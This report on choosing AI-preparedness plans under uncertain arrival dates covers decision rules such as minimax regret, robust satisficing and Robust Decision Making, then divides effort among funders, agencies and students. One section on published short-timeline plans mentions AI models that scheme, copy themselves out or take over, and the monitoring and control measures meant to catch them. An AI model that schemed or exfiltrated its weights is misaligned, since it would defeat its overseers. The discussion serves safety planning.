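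Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considered maximin "utterly untenable" for statistics and gave the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing the ladder has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it breaks. Someone following maximin compares only the worst payoff of each option, so they replace the ladder even after tests suggest that it is sound.

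A maximin planner, who picks the option with the best worst case, can ignore useful evidence even when it is free. Suppose a ladder may be defective. Throwing it away means losing 1, using it if it is defective means losing 10, and a free test is right 90% of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who relies on the test will lose 1 nine times out of ten and 10 the other time, or 1.9 on average. That is worse than the certain loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away, so a maximin planner ignores the test. The same planner might ignore good evidence that AI will arrive late, because early arrival would still be possible.

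### Minimax regret

Savage's remedy was to compare each result with the best result available in the same future. The difference is called regret, though Savage preferred "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly implied that people always find out what they missed. In the ladder example, always throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if it is sound. Relying on the test has an average regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. The largest regret is 0.9 with the test and 2 without it, so a planner who minimizes the largest regret uses the evidence from the test.

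Minimax regret can still lead to odd choices. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and refusing could each turn out to be equally large mistakes, so the rule favours flipping a coin, which halves the largest average regret. Savage thought almost anyone would consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. The rule leaves out this kind of knowledge because it gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one.

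He therefore defended the rule only for some cases. It is most acceptable when the option it picks has a maximum regret that is small compared with the regrets other serious options could bring in plausible futures. A planner can then tell a sceptical adviser that the most they can lose is a modest, known amount. The funder's table fits this case fairly well, because the mix has a maximum regret of 4 and the other options have 9 and 10.

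#### A rule for people who disagree

Savage also adapted the idea for groups whose members want the same results but hold different probabilities, like a jury. Each member works out how much worse the group's choice is, on their own odds, than their favourite option. The group then picks the option that keeps the largest of these losses as small as possible. For three colleagues who hold the three sets of odds above, the losses are:

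| Group's choice | Loss to the 30/40/30 colleague | Loss to the 70/20/10 colleague | Loss to the 10/30/60 colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 1.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Slow-building work | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Mix | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The mix wins because nobody thinks it is a serious mistake, although two of the three would have chosen something else.

Savage himself called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. If 99 colleagues held the 70/20/10 odds and one held the 10/30/60 odds, they would still choose the mix, whereas minimising the average loss would lead them to choose urgent work. Members might also lie about their odds to get the decision they prefer, though in this example the group would still choose the mix even if the second colleague claimed to be certain of early arrival and the third of late arrival.

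People who disagree can also agree in advance to act on evidence they have yet to collect. Savage described Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on which side has won a vote. Peter is sure that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is sure that 55% voted against. If they agree to bet on whichever side leads in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each expects only about a 0.08% chance that the sample will favour the losing side. Both can accept this deal without first changing their minds, though one of them will probably be unhappy with it after seeing the sample.

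### Good enough in most futures

Researchers who study deep uncertainty often prefer robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, distinguish two versions. A planner can count the futures in which an option does well enough, or count the plausible sets of odds under which its expected value is high enough. If the threshold is an expected value of 7, the mix meets it under all three colleagues' odds, and each of the other options meets it under only one colleague's.

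An option can be good enough under far more odds than those under which it is best. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to every possible way of dividing 100% among the three futures. The mix has an expected value of at least 7 under all of these odds, while slow-building work reaches that level under about 45% of them and urgent work under about 23%. An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, instead counts the odds under which each option is best. The mix and slow-building work then tie at 40%, and urgent work gets 20%.

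Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two counts to voting systems. Counting first places resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates split the vote. If the funder listed two slightly different mixes, the two would split the 40%, and slow-building work would win. Counting acceptable results resembles approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Both mixes would then keep their full support.

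The choice of plan can depend heavily on the standard for "good enough". If the funder demands a payoff of 9 instead of 5, the mix fails in every future, while urgent work and slow-building work each succeed in one. A planner should therefore set the standard before seeing the results and base it on something outside the comparison, such as the smallest team that can test a new model properly. The planner should also discard any option that is worse than another in every future, because such an option can still meet the standard.

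Even with these precautions, the case for satisficing is incomplete. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that approval voting may be better than counting first places but still not be the best way to combine conflicting probabilities, and other voting methods need no standard for what is good enough.

### Finding the threshold

The funder can calculate the probability at which the decision would change without settling the odds. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and suppose that middle and late arrival are equally likely. Urgent work then has an expected value of 10p + 3.5(1 − p), and the mix has 7p + 7.5(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 4/7, or about 57%. By the same method, slow-building work and the mix are equal when p is 25%.

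| Chance of early arrival | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Slow-building work |
| 25% to 57% | Mix |
| Above 57% | Urgent work |

Colleagues who put early arrival at 30% and 50% would both choose the mix, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. The same is true of the two planners who gave different weights to the early and late groups of forecasters, because their distributions put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2030 at 39% and 33%.

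When the colleagues' odds fall on either side of a threshold, they know which question to investigate and how much expected value a mistake would lose. Close to the threshold, two options have almost the same expected value, so a funder who misjudges the chance of early arrival by ten points around 57% loses at most 0.7. A funder who chose urgent work when the true odds were 10/30/60 would lose 5.7.

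The funder should then test the assumption that middle and late arrival are equally likely. If late arrival is impossible, urgent work beats the mix once the chance of early arrival passes 40%. If middle arrival is impossible, the threshold is 67%. Anyone who puts the chance of early arrival below 40% can reject urgent work without estimating how likely the other two periods are, and anyone who puts it above 67% can accept it.

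People may also dispute the payoffs. If the mix has a payoff of 5 instead of 7 when AI arrives early, it is the best option only when the chance of early arrival is between 33% and 44%. The funder might then learn more by investigating how well a mixed programme would work at short notice than by commissioning another forecast.

### Robust Decision Making

Three futures fit on a page, but a real plan may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around the turn of the century, uses computers to search for thresholds among many of them at once. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with methods that use models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. The work goes in four steps, which the participants usually repeat several times:

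1. List the options. The participants also agree on their goals, write down what they can't control, and build a model of how these things combine to produce results.
2. Run every option through many futures. Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and an analysis may use hundreds or thousands of them.
3. Find the conditions in which each option fails. A search program looks for a short description that covers most of the failures, such as "costs rise quickly and demand stays low".
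4. Repair the plan. The participants add measures aimed at those conditions, run the new version through the futures again, and check what it costs when the old version would have worked.

In conventional analysis, people first agree on the assumptions and then calculate the best option. In robust decision making (RDM), they start with the options and discuss only the assumptions that affect which option they would choose.

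The funder could do a small version by hand. Suppose the mix's payoffs also depend on how quickly its projects can hire. With quick hiring, the payoffs are 7, 7 and 8, as before. With slow hiring, the payoff for early arrival drops to 3 and the other two stay the same. If the funder needs a payoff of at least 5, the mix fails in one of the six futures, when hiring is slow and AI arrives early.

The funder could repair it by giving part of the money to teams that already have staff. Suppose this version scores 6, 6 and 7 however quickly the others hire. It never falls below 5, but it scores 1 less than the original in five of the six futures and 3 more in the sixth, where hiring is slow and arrival is early. The change raises the average score if the chance of that sixth future is above 25%. A funder who must avoid failure might accept the change even if that chance is lower.

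#### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

David Robalino and Robert Lempert applied the approach to climate policy in 2000. Economists generally agree that any plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions should include a carbon price. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should also subsidise low-carbon technology. Standard economic models handle this question badly because the answer depends on how new technology spreads, so the pair simulated many separate energy users who learn about new technology from one another.

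The model had 30 uncertain inputs. A search program found 1,611 varied combinations of them that all reproduced economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. Their projected emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of the 21st century.

Robalino and Lempert tested four policies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. They measured regret in lost economic output. The tax and the combination consistently beat the other two, so the choice was between them. Of the five inputs that mattered most for emissions, four concerned obstacles to the spread of technology, such as users' reluctance to take risks, and the fifth was the damage from climate change.

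A tax alone did best when technology spread easily and climate damage was low, and the combination did better otherwise. The combination was only slightly worse in the futures that favoured the tax alone, while the tax was much worse in many of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad describe the combination as preferable when the chances of serious climate damage and of obstacles to technology are both moderate or large. Readers who disagree about those chances can each find their position on a chart of the results, much as colleagues can compare their odds of early arrival with 57%.

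Robalino and Lempert closely examined only a few of the 30 uncertain inputs. To check the others, they had a program search for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence about what the model implies, but weaker evidence about actual policy, because every future in the search came from the same model.

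Later studies have used RDM for water planning. In a study for the US Bureau of Reclamation and the states that share the Colorado River, analysts worked out the best set of measures for each of many futures. They recommended starting with the measures that appeared in most of these sets and adding others as conditions required. An AI funder could do the same by first funding work that belongs in both the best plan for early arrival and the best plan for late arrival.

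#### Attempts to use it for AI

Applications of RDM to AI policy are still only proposals. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how different organisations would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha cites RDM as an alternative to planning from disputed forecasts and proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned response to every scenario, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts. The registry could be used to test whether the plans fit together, but it would not simulate thousands of futures.

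*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, is closer to full robust decision making. It describes a shared model that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a blockade of Taiwan, so that policy organisations could test their plans against them. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal also warns that sharing a model could lead organisations to all make the same mistake instead of different ones.

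Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of inputs that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic data. A model of the path to TED-AI could be checked against far less relevant history, so its range of futures would depend more on its builders' opinions. For now, RDM is probably more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a testing agency could cope with several possible rates of progress, than for simulating the whole transition.

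### Does the list of futures decide the result?

The result of counting the futures in which an option succeeds depends on how the list divides them. In the funder's table, urgent work and slow-building work each succeed, with a payoff of at least 5, in two of the three futures. If the funder divides late arrival into "2046 to 2060" and "after 2060", with the same payoffs in both, slow-building work succeeds in three of the four futures and urgent work in two. Slow-building work now ranks higher, although nothing about the world has changed. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because dividing a future also divides its probability.

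Omitting a future can do more harm. A funder who never considers TED-AI arriving within a year won't discover that the mix has nothing ready by then. Adding more futures doesn't help if they all overlook the same possibility, and anyone who wants a particular answer can leave out the futures that count against it.

RDM's defenders reply that the list of futures is open to challenge. Critics can add the futures they worry about, and a computer can search for cases that would overturn the conclusion. This is an advantage over a single forecast whose assumptions are hard to see. But it works only if people with different views take part, and a computer can search only the futures its model can produce.

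### How an added option can change the choice

The statistician Herman Chernoff identified a related weakness in regret. Suppose the funder learns of a fourth option, an endowment that pays 0 if AI arrives early, 3 in the middle period and 18 if it arrives late. The best possible late payoff rises from 12 to 18, so the late regret of every other option rises by 6.

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
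|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 16 |
| Slow-building work | 9 | 9 |
| Mix | 4 | 10 |
| Endowment | – | 10 |

The funder now switches from the mix to slow-building work because of an option they don't choose. Savage compared this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

Savage replied that nobody had claimed the rule finds the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where people can't say what is best. He found the switch less strange in a group, since a banquet committee about to settle on chicken might reasonably compromise on duck once someone mentioned goose.

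Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, which avoids the problem. The endowment doesn't affect whether the mix yields at least 5, so the mix remains the only option that is good enough in all three futures. They acknowledge an argument for regret from a 2003 study of long-term policy by Lempert and two colleagues, that officials want choices that won't look foolish afterwards beside the alternatives. But a fixed standard is better suited to catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have stopped it, every policy would have a regret of zero despite the catastrophe.

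### Do probabilities come back in?

Expected-value theorists have a more basic objection, which is that choosing which futures to consider already involves assigning probabilities. On this view, leaving a future off the list treats its probability as zero, and counting three futures equally gives each a probability of one-third. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

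Giving equal weight to every possible set of odds doesn't avoid the difficulty, because those odds also average out to one-third for each future. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible reply that if the evidence is too poor to support any exact probability, no single set of odds is correct, so the weights on the sets aren't chances of being correct. They are unsure how convincing this is, and they concede that it doesn't work for weights on futures, since exactly one future will happen.

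Savage's theorem about consistent preferences suggests that any rule that avoids probabilities must give up some consistency. Under minimax regret, adding a new option can reverse the ranking of the others. Maximin violates the condition that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on futures in which they give the same result. For example, if two options do equally badly in the worst future, maximin treats them as equal even when one is much better in every other future.

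Defenders of robust methods can accept most of this. If a plan fails when hiring is slow and AI arrives early, it does so however likely those conditions are. Probabilities matter when planners decide whether a future is plausible enough to include or whether a repair to the plan is worth making. Each party can then use its own odds and see whether the decision changes. The objection therefore shows that robust methods need probabilities, but there is still a practical case for leaving the argument about odds until later.

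The rule that defines the right choice may not be the one that best helps people find it. weeatquince accepts that the ideal choice might maximise true expected value, but argues that calculating expected value can give a false impression of precision when the inputs are guesses. weeatquince also reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, best practice in finance largely moved from estimating how likely each risk was to asking how badly it would damage the firm.

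The shift to newer methods doesn't prove that they lead to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad say that robust satisficing is too new to have a track record on long-term policy, and that evidence that older methods fail doesn't show which replacement is best. Lempert (2025) defends such methods on different grounds in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that they can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. A planning group could test this by checking whether its members agree on more after using the methods than before.

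### Which rule to use

The size and kind of the possible loss should guide the choice of rule. For repeated decisions with modest stakes, such as awarding small grants, few rules do better than expected value, because mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out. When colleagues disagree about the odds for a single large commitment, they can each calculate the expected values, find the thresholds, and use Savage's group rule if they still disagree.

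If the planner could not recover from some outcome, they should first set a minimum acceptable result and reject any option that has a realistic chance of falling below it. Judging what is realistic requires a rough probability, but the planner only has to decide whether the chance is too large to accept. A full RDM study is worth doing mainly when many uncertain quantities interact and the commitment is large, since building the model can be expensive. A page of arithmetic is enough to compare the funder's three options.

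## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

In the funder's payoff table, a mix of urgent and slow-building work did well in every period, but the table didn't show the right proportions. To set them, a planner has to compare projects that produce results within months with projects that take years.

### The timing discount

A planner can make a rough comparison by calculating this for each project:

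value if finished in time × chance of finishing in time × adjustment for neglect and influence

The adjustment is larger when few other people are doing the work, and when the person or organisation doing it can change a lot.

In the Forethought essay, Ord applies the first two terms to writing a book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed.

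The discount is much larger for someone who, at the end of 2026, gives even odds to transformation before 2028. That view is close to AI Futures Project's November forecast for TED-AI. The table compares a book with a policy briefing that takes six months. It assumes that Ord gives the briefing a 2% chance of coming too late and the even-odds planner gives it 25%.

| Forecast | Value the briefing keeps | Value the book keeps | How many times better the book must be |
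|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 20% within five years | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Even odds before 2028, 60% within five years | 75% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Even odds before 2028, 75% within five years | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Even odds before 2028, 90% within five years | 75% | 10% | 7.5 |

Whether to write the book depends both on the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2028, here put at even odds, and on what the planner expects in the following four years if it doesn't. A planner who thinks that AI would then probably be a long way off can still justify slow projects.

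A required ratio of three would rule out many slow projects, but not all. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

The calculation treats a late project as worthless, which can exaggerate the loss, since a doctoral student, for example, may publish useful papers before finishing. The calculation can also understate the loss if the planner counts only the time needed to complete the work. A report that comes out a month before the event has almost no time to influence anyone, so the lead time should include the time the work needs to take effect, as Ord's five years do.

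How neglected a field is can matter more than the deadline. Ord expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, so direct work is more valuable now. If this doubles the value of the briefing, the book must be almost 2.5 times as good on Ord's forecast, and six times as good for an even-odds planner who sees a 75% chance of arrival within five years.

### When the benefits come year by year

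A career produces benefits every year, so a single finishing date doesn't describe it well. In an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin gives the example of a master's degree in public policy. The student would be at university in 2027 and 2028, then 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which the degree would have no further effect. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the degree would only break even, since five years at 1.4 times normal effectiveness equal the seven normal years the student would otherwise have worked.

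Levin then replaces the arrival date with the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. Some of those decisions will come before transformative AI and others after it. The shares come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who endorsed them in conversation. To allow for neglect and influence, Levin counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work in 2029–2036, and later work as one-third as effective. The last column shows how the result changes with milder multipliers of 1.5 and two-thirds:

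| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after Levin's multipliers | Share after milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% |

Without multipliers, taking the degree means giving up the 15 points before 2029 and adding 40% to the next 45 points, or 18, so it is worth taking. With Levin's multipliers, the loss triples to 45 points while the gain is still 18.

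Levin admits that the multipliers could be totally wrong, since they are adapted from survey answers to a slightly different question. The student doesn't need much precision, because they should skip the degree if early work is more than 1.2 times as effective as later work. But a funder deciding how much to spend on early arrival would get 44% from one set of guesses and 24% from the other.

### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

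Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because it would come when people are least prepared. Levin gives two more reasons to favor early arrival, both from Greenblatt. If AI comes late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have worked on the problem, so each person's contribution now matters less. People can also aim their work better if AI comes early, because they already know which companies, techniques and political leaders are likely to be involved.

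Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds that an early arrival would probably be more dangerous. If AI automates its own research soon, they expect it to improve faster afterward than it would if this happened later. Many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones, and these methods work less well when capabilities increase suddenly.

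Some readers of Ord's essay accepted a broad range of dates but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. They argued in part that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. A team that learns to test models in 2027 can still test them in 2037, but a training scheme that produces its first testers in 2037 can't help if AI arrives in 2027. This is a good reason to start with early work when two projects look equally valuable, but it doesn't show that the early project would become as valuable as one designed for the long run.

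Other readers doubted that people working on AI risk are as well hedged as Ord believes. They argued that much research on problems other than keeping AI under control assumes there will be years to apply the results, and rarely explains how anyone would solve those problems without that time. They preferred to hedge by slowing AI down. A slowdown would allow many slow projects to be ready in time, but a planner has to discount that benefit because a binding limit in 2027 is unlikely.

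### Why late arrival deserves a share

Some projects grow for years. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, in 2009. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, so a planner who uses them to estimate the value of a new organisation should allow for the many that stay small or shut down.

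MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would leave it with two to six times its current resources. They warn that a movement can also fade or lose sight of its aims, and that fewer excellent opportunities may remain once governments and other funders have taken up the problem.

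The world will also change. The Forethought essay describes a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in 2035. By then, different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have transformed public opinion about AI. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should rely less on the details of today's world and be more open to ideas that could not work yet.

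This uncertainty makes some late-arrival work less attractive too. Levin points out that researchers preparing for a distant arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then, while someone with a master's degree can adapt. Investing in people and institutions is therefore usually a safer way to prepare for late arrival than making detailed plans.

If well-known people name a year for the arrival of transformative AI and it passes without incident, the public may stop listening to them. Ord expected some of this in 2027, because many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. An organisation can easily protect itself by publishing a range of dates and explaining what it will do if AI comes late.

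#### How the answer depends on the work

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. They distinguish between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future if no takeover happens. The value of preventing a takeover depends partly on how good the future would be without one. They estimate that this future would be 30–50% better if automation came by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize extreme power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

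They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well exceed that threshold and should lean towards early arrival. They think funders should lean towards 2035, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two. They tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in other ways focus on later dates such as 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

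The percentages are much less reliable than the method. MacAskill and Taylor say that on another day they could easily have estimated that the future goes best if transformative AI arrives early. The difference between people and money has firmer support, since it depends only on new staff taking time to train.

### Published plans for early arrival

Planners preparing for early arrival can start from several published plans. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* at the start of 2025. His median date for an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027. He argued that anyone who gave that timeline more than a 10% chance should want a plan for it, and that AI companies should publish their plans in detail.

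Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals:

- **Secure the model weights.** By the time AI can replace a top researcher, companies should reach at least the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND. Otherwise somebody could steal the model, or the model could copy itself out, and safety measures at the original company would no longer protect anyone.
- **Make sure the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not successfully scheming.** Scheming means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Companies could then use this AI to make its successors safe.

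His assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Researchers have only improved versions of existing tools, governments make no major treaty, and companies accept a delay of at most three months. If people can read the model's reasoning, the main defence is for companies to monitor that reasoning and the model's actions closely. If they can't, the main defence is "control", which means assuming that the model is scheming and limiting the harm it could do. To keep the reasoning readable, he would accept twice the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones.

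Hobbhahn calls the plan a minimum and compares it to fitting a car with brakes before considering airbags. He also admits an inconsistency, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to make those sacrifices.

Researchers at Anthropic proposed another approach for short timelines, called Bumpers. When tests find signs that a model is misaligned, developers rewind the later stage of its training and try again, using what they learned. They keep watching the model after release, and rewind and retrain it again if they see serious warning signs. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and explain why the problem is so hard.

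Both plans leave most of the work to companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan by AI Futures Project that depends on governments instead. The US and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both could inspect. The plan aims to make cheating impossible, so neither country has to trust the other.

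A company could build a basic monitoring system in months, while strong security and an inspection regime would probably take years. A planner who expects early arrival should therefore start first on security and the diplomacy needed for inspections, even though monitoring would bring quicker results.

### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much their value depends on the arrival date. Some are worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, or through a completely different technology. For a government, these include securing technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if transformative AI arrives early, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it arrives late. Officials who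 adopt either of these should openly state which timeline they are assuming.

They also match the timing of policies to three areas:

| Area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability exists, planning for the earlier plausible dates | The danger can begin before a product is on sale |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Skills and research programmes take years to build, and stopping and restarting is costly |
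| Jobs and wages | When effects appear in the economy, using systems built beforehand | People can measure job losses, but new benefit systems take years to set up |

Some of these "any timeline" policies would come too late if transformative AI arrives very soon. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. A testing centre that opens in 2030 is useful if AI arrives in 2035 or 2050, but not if it arrives in 2028. Planners should list a lead time for each policy and look for a smaller version that could start sooner, such as borrowing testers from a university.

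#### The costs of preparing too much and too little

A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments may make rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a country that prepared in the 2020s has only built up its technical talent and testing capacity earlier than it needed to.

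Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage openly shared software and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, and because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. Taken to extremes, the lopsided-cost argument could justify almost any spending on safety.

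One recommendation is to look for measures that help in many futures. That works for capacity to test AI systems, but some measures have large costs as well as large benefits. Planners need to know how much those measures reduce the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that being unprepared for arrival by the end of 2027 would cause $100 billion of damage, and an agency wants $100 million for a programme to reduce that risk. The spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the damage by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the chance of arrival by then is 23%, the programme must lower the chance of damage by about 0.4 points in the cases where AI does arrive. To justify the spending, the agency has to estimate this reduction as well as the size of the damage.

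The case for preparing early is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as hiring testers. Strict rules on what companies may build need direct evidence that they would work.

### One person's choice and the community's portfolio

People working on AI should prepare as a group for a range of arrival dates, but each person doesn't have to prepare for the whole range. Someone who splits their time evenly between a doctorate and urgent policy work may do both badly. Two people can cover the same range better if each takes one of the tasks.

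Individuals deciding where to work should consider what the community lacks. Suppose 100 people work on AI risk, and ideally 45 of them would prepare for early arrival. If 60 are already preparing for early arrival, the next newcomer should prepare for late arrival, even if they think early arrival is more likely. Fit still matters, and someone with rare skills in computer security might do more good by joining the 60.

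Nobody has measured well how effort is actually divided between early and late arrival. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival, but says it is hard to know. Levin is unsure whether the field is far from the 44% that the multipliers imply. A large funder could commission a count of staff and grants by when their work should be useful, which would help everyone else decide where to put their effort.

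### Three sample divisions

These three hypothetical planners all use the distribution built earlier, which gives TED-AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 39% by 2030 and 52% by 2035. Their divisions of effort are illustrative.

| Planner | Ready within a year | Ready in one to five years | Ready in more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing agency | 40% of budget | 40% | 20% |
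| Grant-maker with $100 million | 30% of budget | 50% | 20% |
| Student with little experience | 25% of time | 75% | – |

#### The government agency

The agency spends 40% on measures that could work by the end of 2027. It writes an emergency plan, arranges to test unreleased models and signs contracts with outside specialists it can call on quickly. It spends another 40% on permanent staff and laboratories, which would be useful on most timelines.

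The last 20% goes to legal powers and faster procedures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some reforms of slow institutions are feasible only before AI speeds up everything else, which is a reason to begin this work immediately even though it looks like work for late arrival. The US medicines regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of advisory meetings, and it held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, a month's delay would hold back as much progress as a ten-month delay does today.

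The agency's most likely error is to wait for the experts to agree. Ord argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, and that by then only hurried and blunt responses will remain.

#### The grant-maker

The grant-maker's split between quick and slow grants depends on how quickly good opportunities run out. Suppose the first $30 million of quick grants goes to teams that are ready to start and produces 3 units of value per million. After that, suitable staff are scarce, and each further million produces only 1 unit. Slow grants produce 2 units per million if they finish by the end of 2030.

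With a 12% chance that quick grants come too late, the first $30 million spent on them is worth 2.6 units per million, and any more is worth 0.9. Slow grants keep 61% of their value, or 1.2 units per million, so the best plan is to spend $30 million on quick grants and $70 million on slower ones. Of the $70 million, the grant-maker puts $50 million into training researchers and building organisations, and $20 million into new fields and a reserve. MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders might later be able to use a reserve to hire large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

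The division is sensitive to the forecast. If the grant-maker thought quick grants had a 25% chance of coming too late and slow grants a 70% chance, extra quick grants would be worth 0.75 units per million and slow ones 0.6. The whole budget should then go to quick grants, despite the shortage of staff.

Planners can mistake money spent for work done. In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to seven and a half years. A grant would shorten that time only if METR could find more people able to do the work.

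#### The student

Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises people to plan around the years when they could have the most impact, which may include years after AGI arrives. Those years will differ for a senior official, who can influence decisions today, and a new graduate, who may need training before having much influence.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Todd says a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years. This is slightly optimistic if the student achieves nothing else during that year. Gaining 0.2 years' worth of work annually takes five years to make up the lost year, so the student breaks even six years after starting, at the end of 2032. There is about a 44% chance that TED-AI will have arrived by then. Training that raises productivity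 by 50% breaks even three years after starting, and Todd thinks many people can gain more than 20% by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

Inexperience can also change the result of Levin's example, which assumes that the student would be as effective before 2029 as afterwards. If the student's early work would be less than 40% as effective as their later work, skipping the degree gains fewer than 18 of the 45 points, and the degree is worth taking.

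The sample student therefore spends three-quarters of their time on training and the rest on work that could help soon, such as a short research project that also shows employers what they can do. A course that teaches useful skills in its first year is better than one that is useful only once completed, because the student can leave early with those skills if AI advances quickly. The student's main risk is copying someone with more influence. An experienced researcher may be right to focus entirely on the next two years, but a student who does the same could miss the training that would have made their work valuable.

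## Setting signals for revising the plan

The testing agency, the grant-maker and the student all divided their effort using the same forecast, which new evidence will change. They can prepare for this by deciding in advance which evidence to look for and how each result would change their plans. Some measures can wait for that evidence, but others have to start before it arrives.

### When waiting for evidence pays

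Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wild land that people could develop now or leave alone, but couldn't restore once they had developed it. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because they can still choose either use later. Development therefore has to beat preservation by a margin, even for people who care only about the average result.

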